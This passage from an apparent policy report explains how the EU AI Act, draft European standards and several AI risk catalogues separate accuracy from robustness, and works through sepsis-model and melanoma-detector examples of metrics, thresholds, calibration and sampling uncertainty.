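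The AI Act's boundary between robustness and cybersecurity also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity to include protection against accidental as well as deliberate threats. Nolte and colleagues argue that this split is artificial and that it matters for certification. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Such a certificate might include protection against an accidental server failure, but it is unclear whether that part would help the provider, since the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness.

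The required level of protection may differ too. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks, so Nolte and colleagues read the robustness duty as stricter. They suggest this is because providers have more control over accidents than over attackers, who keep adapting. This explanation isn't entirely convincing, since the provider of a retinal classifier doesn't control the lighting in a clinic or the hospital's choice of camera. The difference may also be small in practice, because on their reading providers balance robustness against the other requirements, and an acceptable risk can remain.

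Paragraph 4 of Article 15 requires organisational measures for robustness, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. A clinic might reduce accidental errors by training staff to take better photographs, and reduce tampering by limiting who can edit the files. Article 15 mentions only the first kind of measure, although Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions.

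The separation matters most for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which the Act regulates separately from high-risk systems. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty for robustness. Providers must protect these models against jailbreaks and theft, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the models to cope with noisy data or a distribution shift. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, Article 15 requires that system to be robust. Nolte and colleagues found no explanation for the omission in the Act and suspect that it came from the political negotiations, since the first draft of the law didn't cover general-purpose models.

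### From one draft standard to two

JTC 21 at first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in the same document. StandICT.eu, an initiative that supports European standards work, published a call for experts titled *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*. The call describes a single AI Trustworthiness Framework that would cover five of the Commission's ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

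The committee then divided the framework, numbered EN 18229 (prEN 18229 in draft), into two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to ISS, the Serbian standards body. Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The project for Part 2 began on 15 May 2025, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 was to set high-level requirements for all sectors and provide a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. ISS recorded that a comment period on this combined draft of accuracy and robustness requirements ended on 6 January 2026.

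JTC 21 has since divided the series again, and each of the five topics now has its own part:

| Part of EN 18229 | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Logging | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| **2** | Transparency | Draft planned for January 2027 |
| **3** | Human oversight | Public enquiry in Germany closed on 7 October 2026 |
| **4** | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
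| **5** | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

The German records list the same starting date for DIN's accuracy and robustness projects. Neither record includes a reason for the split. The five parts now match five consecutive items in the Commission's request, but that doesn't show why the committee made the change.

Since the reorganisation, the number prEN 18229-2 no longer reliably identifies one standard. StandICT.eu lists it as the transparency standard. DIN's entry still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but its summary describes transparency. A citation therefore needs the subject and date as well as the number. A comment on Part 2 from early 2026 probably concerns the old combined draft.

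Little is known about the content of the new parts. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy across sectors. JTC 21 is also preparing prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision systems, which would be more directly useful than Part 4 to the developer of a retinal classifier. StandICT.eu describes it in ISO's terms, as measuring the quality of results to assess functional suitability. Cybersecurity has its own standard outside the series, prEN 18282. According to StandICT.eu, its scope repeats the list of attacks in Article 15(5), including adversarial examples. If the drafts keep to these scopes, a provider will test its classifier on blurred photographs under one standard and on deliberately altered ones under another.

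### Whether one standard can fit every system

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general robustness standard can guide providers. They argue that the relevant perturbations depend on the use, the data and the model, so a standard for every sector will not specify what a system must be robust to. Providers would then have to interpret the standard themselves, and some might choose whatever tests were convenient.

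They support this with two published studies of medical image classifiers, both using the same broad type of neural network. One study attacked a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, using six kinds of adversarial example at three strengths each. The other trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays. Both studies reported how well the classifier separated diseased from healthy cases with and without the attack or change of data, but the tests had almost nothing else in common. This shows that similar systems can undergo very different robustness tests. It is weaker evidence that they should be tested differently, because the cancer classifier might also fail at another hospital, and the researchers' choice of test may reflect their interests as much as the risks.

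The Commission's request gives the objection some support. It allows standards for particular sectors and requires general standards to include, at a minimum, a range of technical options that a provider can assess for its own system. It also calls for accuracy tools and metrics specific to certain systems where these are justified. It includes no such instruction for robustness, although the right test for robustness arguably varies at least as much between systems.

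There is still a good case for general standards. The Commission expects technology-neutral standards to create equal conditions for competing companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, and to lower costs indirectly. For example, a small company that sells one classifier to hospitals and another to schools could use the same terms and procedures for both. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, also prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for providers to select suitable tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible to write general requirements that do this, but they accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain.

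A general standard can be demanding without listing every perturbation. It could require each provider to document its own domain and thresholds, as the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 on neural networks does, and also to justify leaving any likely change untested. A retinal classifier and a program that grades exams would then undergo different tests under the same standard. Tamponi and colleagues, writing when the ISO/IEC document was still only planned, expected it to be too general.

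Such a procedure wouldn't fully answer their objection, because an assessor still needs some basis for rejecting a weak justification. If a provider claims that its hospitals will never change cameras, a general standard gives the assessor a reason to ask for evidence, but a standard for retinal imaging could require tests on several cameras. Tamponi and colleagues propose adding domain-specific standards to the general ones, along with lists of relevant perturbations and a shared collection of recommended tests that providers could help to update. StandICT.eu likewise described the original framework as an entry point to more detailed standards, so the two sides agree on much of the structure but differ over how often the detailed layer is necessary. Nobody can judge how much detail the general layer will contain until JTC 21 releases a draft of Part 5.

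### The new dates

The original AI Act would have applied most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026.

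Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, law enforcement and employment (for example, ranking job applicants). It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I because they are regulated products, such as a retinal classifier regulated as a medical device, or safety components of such products.

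Machinery is an exception because the amendment moves it to a section of Annex I where Article 15 doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit particular duties for other regulated products whose own safety laws already give the same protection.

Systems already in use may be exempt from Article 15 for longer. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a classifier before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption can discourage providers from making older systems more robust, because a company that redesigns its classifier to cope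 with a new camera could bring it under the Act, while a competitor's unchanged model would remain exempt.

The accuracy and robustness standards may not be ready when Article 15 first applies. CEN's record for the logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about a year after the draft went to enquiry. If the accuracy and robustness standards took as long, both drafts would have to reach enquiry by early December 2026 to be published in time, and the Commission would still have to review them before citing them. The Commission's request for the standards set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which has passed, and expires on 28 February 2027. Article 15 doesn't depend on the standards, so if they are late, providers will have to show by other means that their systems are accurate and robust enough.

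## How risk catalogues classify wrong and unstable outputs

The European standards bodies now plan separate documents for accuracy and robustness, but published risk catalogues divide failures less clearly. If a hospital's classifier gets worse after the hospital buys a new camera, one catalogue would list the failure under accuracy, another would list it under a joint heading, and a third has no entry that clearly fits. The catalogues differ mainly in whether they sort risks by where in a system's life they begin, the harm they lead to, or the legal clause behind them.

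### Sorting by origin

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is a list that companies use to decide which risks apply to a planned system. It groups risks by where they originate: in the training data, at inference (when the trained model processes new inputs), in the output, in the actions of AI agents, or in non-technical matters such as governance (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, *AI Risk Atlas*, 2025). Within each group, it sorts risks by "dimension", such as accuracy, robustness or fairness. IBM added the group for agents between March and July 2025. An IBM project page still listed only four origins in March 2026, but *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), a paper from October, lists all five.

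The Atlas has an entry for "poor model accuracy". According to IBM's *Poor model accuracy risk for AI*, last updated in February 2025, this occurs when a model's performance is "insufficient to the task it was designed for". IBM gives two possible causes, incorrect engineering and changes to the model's expected inputs, the second of which is a distribution shift. Under IBM's definition, a retinal classifier that begins to miss haemorrhages because of a new camera has an accuracy problem.

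The February 2025 index of IBM's *AI risk atlas* listed data poisoning, four attacks on models in use, and hallucination under its robustness dimension. None of these entries concerns an ordinary change in operating conditions, such as a new camera. Two of the attacks, extraction and prompt leaking, aim to obtain information and needn't make any output wrong.

By July 2025, the Atlas again had six robustness entries, but four of them now concerned agents. IBM had moved inference-time attacks to other headings, such as "prompt attacks" and "model-behavior manipulation". The number of accuracy entries had grown from one to three, two of them about training data. IBM's software still reflects the old arrangement in its internal label for evasion attacks (IBM's term for adversarial examples), which contains the word "robustness" in output from November 2025 printed in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*.

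Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act as almost the reverse of the February arrangement, with robustness covering accidental changes and cybersecurity covering deliberate attacks. A provider that copied the index's "robustness" entries into its Article 15 file would list attacks but omit accidental changes, such as the camera example.

### Sorting by effect

The MIT AI Risk Repository compiles 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them in two ways (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2026). Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Its Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by effect into seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The latest release, Version 4, came out in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

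The MIT AI Risk Repository puts accuracy and robustness in the same subdomain, 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes this subdomain as covering systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". The subdomain's title is broader than this description, because a classifier that performs badly every day under constant conditions, with the same camera in the same clinic, also lacks capability.

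Some wrong outputs belong in other subdomains because they do a different kind of harm. False information that misleads users falls under 3.1, and accuracy that depends on a person's group falls under 1.3, which is part of discrimination. A speech recogniser that works better for men than for women is an example of unequal treatment here, although it could count as a performance or robustness issue under the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3.

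Each of the 1,725 risks is a category or subcategory from one of the source documents, so a failure that ten frameworks describe can appear ten times. Slattery and colleagues compare the confusion in the field to what psychologists call "jingle jangle fallacies", where people use the same name for different things or different names for the same thing. Their example is "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance. "Robustness" is also used to mean different things.

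NIST's Generative AI Profile (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024) is a companion to the 2023 framework and covers systems that generate text, images or other content. NIST lists twelve risks and labels each by its outcome, object or source. One is confabulation, the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users.

NIST's list of risks doesn't include robustness, and failures under changed conditions are spread across several entries. For example, NIST places weaker performance in some languages under harmful bias and manipulated prompts under information security. It also links each risk to characteristics in its 2023 framework. For confabulation, these include safety, fairness, explainability and "valid and reliable", the heading that covers both accuracy and robustness.

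### Sorting by legal clause

The AI Act imposes duties without listing the technical risks behind them. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) tried to infer those risks from the text. They split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, and four raters judged whether each one mainly addressed an AI-specific risk, a management process or documentation. The researchers weighted each vote by the rater's confidence, at 0.33, 0.66 or 1, so one confident vote for "process" would outweigh two hesitant votes for "risk", worth 0.66 together.

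Twenty-seven of the requirements (31%) ended up in the risk group. Each rater described the risk behind every requirement they had placed there, and two researchers merged the 107 descriptions into 40 "risk sources".

This list has separate entries for "insufficient accuracy", "lack of robustness" and vulnerability to cyberattacks. All three come from one sentence, Article 15(1), so their separation reflects the law's wording and is not evidence that the failures have different causes.

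The list has separate entries for data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs, but not for distribution shift, because the Act never explicitly mentions it. Schnitzer and colleagues call the list a minimum, since Article 9 requires providers to identify other foreseeable risks. They also warn that the raters all worked at the same institution and had similar backgrounds in AI. Raters agreed least on which requirements address AI-specific risks, with a score of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The analysis reflects the law as of May 2026, so its dates for the high-risk rules are no longer current.

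| Catalogue | Sorting principle | Wrong output under expected conditions | Worse output under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IBM** | Origin | Poor model accuracy | Poor model accuracy |
| **MIT AI Risk Repository** | Cause and effect, separately | 7.3, 3.1 or 1.3, depending on the harm | Usually 7.3 |
| **NIST's Generative AI Profile** | Outcome, object or source | Confabulation | No single entry |
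| **Schnitzer and colleagues** | Legal clause | Insufficient accuracy | Lack of robustness |

### Where hallucination belongs

Hallucination is fluent generated content that is false or unsupported. IBM's *Hallucination risk for AI*, updated in June 2025, places it under robustness. The entry doesn't explain why, and its example fits accuracy better. A lawyer who used ChatGPT for research on an aviation injury claim filed a brief citing cases that didn't exist. Asked whether the cases were fake, the chatbot replied that they were real. Nothing in the example suggests an altered input or a change in conditions, so the answers seem to have been simply wrong.

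NIST's definition provides a better argument for robustness because it includes not only false content but also outputs that contradict what the system generated earlier in the same context. Such contradictions resemble instability, since the model's answer changes after more text is added to the conversation. They also mean that at least one of the model's statements is false.

IBM and NIST also compare the output with different things. IBM defines hallucination as content that is inaccurate or untruthful "with respect to the model's training data or input". Suppose a medical chatbot repeats an outdated drug dose from its training data. Read literally, IBM's definition excludes this error because the output matches the training data, but NIST's includes it if the chatbot sounds confident. Suppose instead that the chatbot summarises a patient's record and adds a true fact that the record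 doesn't contain. NIST's definition also covers outputs that diverge from the input, so the summary could contain a confabulation even though it is accurate.

IBM's catalogue has another entry, "function calling hallucination", for agents, which can act through other software. Bagehorn and colleagues describe it as an agent calling the wrong function or supplying the wrong details, such as ordering a blood test for patient 241 instead of patient 214. If a chatbot only writes the wrong number in a summary, IBM's ordinary hallucination entry applies.

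In MIT's Domain Taxonomy, hallucination fits "false or misleading information" (3.1) better than "lack of capability or robustness" (7.3), because the harm comes from users believing the false output. Schnitzer and colleagues have no entry for hallucination, and their nearest is "insufficient accuracy".

The label matters because it can influence which test people choose. A tester who thinks of hallucination as a robustness problem might reword a question and see whether the answer changes. A chatbot that invents the same court case every time would pass that test, and the tester would catch the error only by checking whether the case exists.

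### One hospital failure under each framework

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, offers a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on past hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored 0.63 on the same kind of ranking score as in Tang's camera test, where 0.5 is chance, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert setting examined, it missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis. That version of the model is several years old, but the case is still useful because its label depends on something the study couldn't measure.

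Distribution shift could explain the gap if Michigan's patients or records differed from those Epic had used. Another possible explanation is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, in which case the model might have scored poorly by the researchers' definition even at the hospitals where Epic developed it.

Let A(h, d) be the model's score at hospital h under definition d. Write E for Epic's original hospitals and M for Michigan, and e and w for the definitions that Epic and Wong's team used. Then

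A(E, e) − A(M, w) = [A(E, e) − A(E, w)] + [A(E, w) − A(M, w)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the definition, and the second is the effect of changing the hospital. Epic reported A(E, e) and the researchers measured A(M, w). Separating the two effects also requires A(E, w), the score at the original hospitals under the researchers' definition.

With 0.80 as Epic's figure, the whole gap is 0.17. If A(E, w) were 0.65, the change of hospital would account for only 0.02 of the gap, and the model would have been weak from the start. If A(E, w) were 0.78, the change of hospital would account for 0.15, and the main problem would be a lack of robustness. Both values of A(E, w) are invented, and the published results are compatible with either.

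Here is how the failure fits each framework, supposing for the AI Act that a provider sold the model in the EU as a high-risk system after Article 15 applies:

| Framework | Possible label | Who would act | Test or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST's 2023 framework** | Not shown to be "valid and reliable" | Any organisation that has adopted the framework | Results in conditions like those of use, with the limits of generalisability |
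| **ISO/IEC 25059** | Poor functional correctness, poor robustness or both | Whoever has chosen to apply the standard | A separate entry for each |
| **EU AI Act** | Failure of the accuracy duty, the robustness duty or both | The provider | Declared accuracy and metrics, and measures for resilience |
| **IBM** | Poor model accuracy, unrepresentative data or unrepresentative risk testing | The model, data or governance team | Depends on the suspected origin |
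| **MIT AI Risk Repository** | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | Nobody specified | None specified |
| **NIST's Generative AI Profile** | None, because the model isn't generative | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| **Schnitzer and colleagues** | Insufficient accuracy, lack of robustness or insufficiently representative data | The provider, under the clause behind the label | None beyond what the Act requires |

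The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers neural networks, so it wouldn't formally apply to Epic's model, which used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The draft's procedure could still help, because an organisation following it would have to decide in advance whether a hospital like Michigan's was inside the model's intended domain.

Under the AI Act, the accuracy and robustness labels could lead to different repairs. A provider that had overstated its model's accuracy could correct the figure in the instructions for use, as long as the lower level was still appropriate for detecting sepsis. That correction would not make the model more resilient to another hospital's records. The tests also differ, because only the robustness label requires a comparable result from another hospital.

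IBM's labels point to different teams as responsible for a failure. If Epic's training patients were unlike Michigan's, the entry is "unrepresentative data", and the data team could collect records from more hospitals. If the test inputs didn't match those expected in use, the entry is "unrepresentative risk testing". Bagehorn and colleagues classify this as a non-technical risk, which points to whoever approved the tests. If an unsuitable definition of sepsis inflated Epic's score, "incorrect risk testing" might fit better, since it covers metrics that measure the wrong thing. All three entries could apply at once, and the Atlas doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Companies choose the risks they consider relevant and can document why they left out the others.

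MIT's Causal Taxonomy allows only one answer each for who or what caused a risk, whether it was intentional and when it arose. A prediction error at a new hospital might be coded as an AI system's unintentional failure after deployment. If Epic's choice of definition caused the error, it would be coded as caused by a human before deployment. Coders can choose "other" if the cause is unclear or lies in the interaction between people and the system. Slattery and colleagues did so for 21% of the risks they coded.

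The label would change again if a hospital replaced the model with a chatbot that summarized each patient's notes. A false statement that a patient had no signs of sepsis would be a confabulation. NIST gives a similar example, in which a confabulated summary of patient information leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis. The patient could suffer the same harm in both cases, but only the chatbot's error falls within the profile.

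### One entry or two

The best reason to keep accuracy and robustness separate is that their remedies differ. If Epic's model was weak even at its original hospitals, its developers would need better predictors or training labels. If it had worked well there, they might only need to retrain or adjust it on local patients. An entry labelled "lack of capability or robustness" doesn't help anyone choose between these remedies.

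The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, uses MIT's categories and had 253 incidents under 7.3 in July 2026. Because 7.3 is a joint entry, the total doesn't show how many of the systems had worked properly until something changed. MIT's Causal Taxonomy doesn't provide this information either, because it records who caused a risk and when, but not whether performance fell. Both kinds of failure usually come to light after deployment. IBM's software links hallucination and poor model accuracy to MIT's "post-deployment" category.

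However, separate entries make double counting more likely. Suppose a sepsis model misses 60 of 100 patients with sepsis at a new hospital but would have missed 40 of 100 at its original one. A risk manager might record all 60 under accuracy and the 20 extra misses under robustness. If the manager then adds the two entries to estimate total harm, the estimate will be based on 80 missed patients, a third more than the actual 60.

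The manager could avoid this by recording 40 misses under accuracy and 20 under robustness, but only with a comparable baseline from the original hospital, which the Michigan researchers didn't have. Even with a good baseline, the manager couldn't tell which 20 patients the model missed because of the move.

Separate headings also don't guarantee consistent use. IBM has separate dimensions for accuracy and robustness but still lists changed inputs as a cause of poor accuracy. Slattery and colleagues found that many existing taxonomies prioritise broad coverage over mutually exclusive categories. This is reasonable for a checklist, where overlapping entries take a little more time but may catch something that a single entry would miss. Overlap is a bigger problem when someone adds up incidents or compares the totals for two risks.

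A catalogue could therefore keep separate entries for accuracy and robustness to help plan tests, but record each failure only once. The record would describe the wrong output, any change in conditions, and how the system performed on the same measure before the change. For the Michigan case, the field for earlier performance would stay blank until someone scored the model on Epic's original patients using the researchers' definition of sepsis.

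## How accuracy is measured and judged sufficient

The same system can get very different accuracy scores depending on how it is measured. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices behind these scores: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical step that also decides which errors matter most. The AI Act, which uses "accuracy" to mean how well a system performs its intended task, leaves most of these decisions to the provider.

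Their running example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose an app screens 100,000 people, of whom 200 have melanoma. A program that always answers "no" is right about the other 99,800, so its statistical accuracy is 99.8%, but it finds no cancers. Compare it with a detector that catches 90% of the melanomas and correctly clears 95% of the people without one:

| | Melanoma | No melanoma |
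|---|---|---|
| **Detector answers "yes"** | 180 true positives (TP) | 4,990 false positives (FP) |
| **Detector answers "no"** | 20 false negatives (FN) | 94,810 true negatives (TN) |

The detector is right in 94,990 cases, an accuracy of 94.99%. This is almost five percentage points lower than the accuracy of the program that never finds anything.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took the example from news coverage of an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. The headline they cite uses the narrower phrase "in ruling out cancer", which may refer to how often the app's negative results are right. That figure can also mislead, because in the example above it is 99.8% for the program that always answers "no", almost as high as the detector's 99.98%.

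### Selecting metrics

Other metrics separate the two programs more clearly:

| Metric | Question | Formula | Detector | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | How many of the people flagged have melanoma? | TP / (TP + FP) | 3.5% | Undefined |
| **Recall, or sensitivity** | How many of the people with melanoma does it flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| **Specificity** | How many of the people without melanoma does it clear? | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% | 100% |
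| **F1** | How good are precision and recall together? | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 6.7% | 0% |

The formulas come from ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification for assessing classifiers. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). A draft successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), was registered on 29 May 2026 and covers more kinds of task.

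TS 4213 advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced. It also recommends looking at trivial baselines, such as always predicting the most common class. In one of its examples, an imaginary classifier sorts 4,964 items into classes A, B and C and gets 85.9% right. Always predicting B would do better, at 86.7%, because 4,305 of the items belong to that class. TS 4213 doesn't make this comparison.

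Statistical accuracy counts every error equally, which is a value judgement that few doctors would accept. A false alarm means an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma can go untreated. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a factor U. If a missed melanoma is U times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is

FP + U × FN.

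If a missed case does U times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 4,990 + 20U for the detector and 200U for the program that always answers "no". The detector does less harm only if U is greater than 4,990/180, or about 28. Choosing between the two by accuracy implicitly treats both kinds of error as equally harmful (U = 1).

A clinic that uses the detector makes a trade-off even if it never chooses a value of U, because it accepts 4,990 false alarms in order to find 180 melanomas. Some philosophers would still object to choosing any value, since doing so assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues take this objection seriously.

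Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers to justify their metrics, but it doesn't prescribe any or set out what a justification must contain. NIST suggests that organisations also record the metrics they considered but didn't use, which would make it harder to quietly drop an unflattering one. CEN's draft standard prEN 18281, *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems*, went to enquiry in March 2026. It has 39 entries for evaluation methods and warns that a single universal metric would give misleading or even meaningless results.

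### Scores behind the answers

Most classifiers don't produce a plain "yes" or "no". They give each case a score, often a probability, and answer "yes" if it exceeds a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but raises more false alarms. TS 4213 includes recall and false positive rates for an imaginary classifier at five thresholds. Applied to the same 100,000 people, they give these results:

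| Decision threshold | Melanomas found | False alarms | Precision | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 36 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% |
| **0.9** | 136 | 1,996 | 6.4% | 97.9% |
| **0.7** | 150 | 2,994 | 4.8% | 97.0% |
| **0.3** | 192 | 13,972 | 1.4% | 86.0% |
| **0.01** | 200 | 58,882 | 0.3% | 41.1% |

The published rates are rounded, so the zero in the top row could represent several hundred false alarms. Accuracy is highest at the threshold where the classifier finds the fewest melanomas. The table also contradicts a remark in TS 4213 that "as precision increases, more true positives are detected", since precision in the table rises as the classifier finds fewer melanomas.

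A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. Joining the five published points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.96, while random scoring would give 0.5. Tang used this kind of ranking score to compare cameras.

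A single AUROC of 0.96 covers all five rows of the table, so it doesn't show whether a clinic will see 2,000 false alarms or 59,000. TS 4213 considers AUROC unsuitable for unbalanced data and prefers the area under the precision-recall curve. It also describes a higher AUROC as "more robust performance", although calculating AUROC involves no change of inputs or conditions. A developer who quotes that phrase as evidence of robustness would be misusing an accuracy result.

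Doctors and patients may also read the scores themselves. If the detector gives each of 1,000 people a 10% chance of melanoma, about 100 of them should have it. If only 40 do, the scores are poorly calibrated. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting cases into bins with similar scores. A common version for yes-or-no questions is

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |sᵦ − oᵦ|,

where n is the number of cases, nᵦ is the number in bin b, sᵦ is their average score and oᵦ is the share who really have the disease.

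A well-calibrated program doesn't necessarily rank people well, or the reverse. A program that gives all 100,000 people a score of 0.2% is perfectly calibrated, because 200 of them have melanoma, but it can't distinguish one person from another. Halving every score of a well-calibrated detector leaves its AUROC unchanged but ruins its calibration. When a disease is rare, large errors in the high scores may also barely change the ECE. The 1,000 people with scores of 10% make up only 1% of those screened, so their error of six percentage points adds just 0.06 points. The older specification, TS 4213, includes no calibration metric, but CEN's draft lists ECE. A provider that follows only TS 4213 could therefore publish a full set of results without checking whether its predicted probabilities match observed rates.

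### Balancing the metrics

A developer with several metrics can report them separately or combine them. Combining them makes systems easier to rank, but the ranking then depends on weights that may be hard to see. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either pulls it down. A more general version, Fβ, lets the developer favour one of them. With precision p and recall r,

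Fβ = (1 + β²)pr / (β²p + r).

TS 4213 describes β as showing how much more important recall is than precision, so a developer who considers a missed melanoma ten times as bad as a false alarm might set β at 10. This would be a mistake. Written in terms of errors, the formula becomes

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP),

so a missed melanoma counts β² times as much as a false alarm, or 100 times if β is 10. The detector scores 6.7% when β is 1, 15.1% when it is 2 and 72.2% when it is 10. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that outsiders will struggle to recover the value judgement from such a score, and suggest that a weighted sum would show the weights more clearly.

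Balanced accuracy, another popular combination, is the average of recall and specificity. The detector scores 92.5%, and the program that always answers "no" scores 50%. This ranks the two more sensibly than statistical accuracy does, but 92.5% sounds reassuring even though more than 96% of the detector's alarms are false.

With three or more classes, developers also have to decide how much each class counts. A macro-average gives every class equal weight, while a micro-average gives every item equal weight, so common classes count for more. In the illustration with classes A, B and C, the classifier has a micro-averaged F1 of 85.9%, slightly below the 86.7% for always answering "B". Its macro-averaged F1 is 63.9%, about twice the 31.0% for always answering "B". TS 4213 allows any average but requires evaluators to report why they chose it.

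The AI Act requires separate accuracy figures for particular people or groups but doesn't explicitly require providers to report each metric separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the same reasoning should apply to metrics, because an auditor can learn more from precision and recall than from F1 alone. Even with separate figures, the developer must still make a value judgement about how low precision may fall in exchange for higher recall when setting a pass mark for each.

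### Measuring on a sample

A test set is a sample, so chance affects the score. If a classifier gets a share p̂ of n independent cases right, an approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

If a system gets 95% of 400 cases correct, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or 2.1 percentage points. The interval runs from 92.9% to 97.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

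The margin of error for recall depends on the number of people with melanoma in the sample, not the total sample size. A random sample of 10,000 people would include about 20 with melanoma. If the detector catches 18 of them and its overall accuracy is 95%, the developer knows the accuracy to within half a point. But the 95% interval for recall runs from about 70% to 97%, calculated by Wilson's method because the simple formula works badly for small samples. Reducing the margin for recall to two points would require roughly 860 people with melanoma, or a random sample of about 430,000 people.

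Some developers estimate the uncertainty in a score by bootstrapping instead of using a formula. They draw many random samples from the test set, putting each case back before drawing the next, and measure how much the score varies between samples. NIST lists this among several standard ways to document uncertainty. TS 4213 recommends statistical tests for differences between models and calls for evaluators who run none to report that.

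Both the formula and ordinary bootstrapping assume that the cases are independent, but ten photographs of one patient's skin are not independent. If some of those photographs are in the training data and others in the test set, the score may also be too high. TS 4213 gives the example of a model that classifies people as native or non-native Spanish speakers from recordings. If the same people appear in training and testing, the model can succeed by recognising their voices. Putting all of one person's samples on the same side of the split avoids this problem. For melanoma, however, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that dividing the data by patient makes it harder to balance properties of the images, such as the device that took them.

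### Results for each group

A detector can perform well on average but poorly for a small group. In another invented breakdown, 190 of the 200 people with melanoma have lighter skin and 10 have darker skin. The detector finds 176 melanomas in the larger group and 4 in the smaller, so its overall recall is still 90%, but recall is 93% for people with lighter skin and 40% for people with darker skin.

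The 40% is uncertain because it comes from only ten cases, and Wilson's method gives an interval from about 17% to 69%. Even 69% would be far below the result for the larger group, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but the developer would need more cases to learn how large it is. Reporting only the average would have hidden the problem, and leaving out the interval would have made the 40% look more certain than it was.

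*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that Annex IV's duty to document results for particular groups already provides guidance on whose results matter, even though the standards are unfinished. NIST suggests breaking results down by race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability and region. TS 4213's reporting list includes the composition of the test data but not the results for each part of it. A provider that reports only what TS 4213 recommends would therefore fall short of Annex IV.

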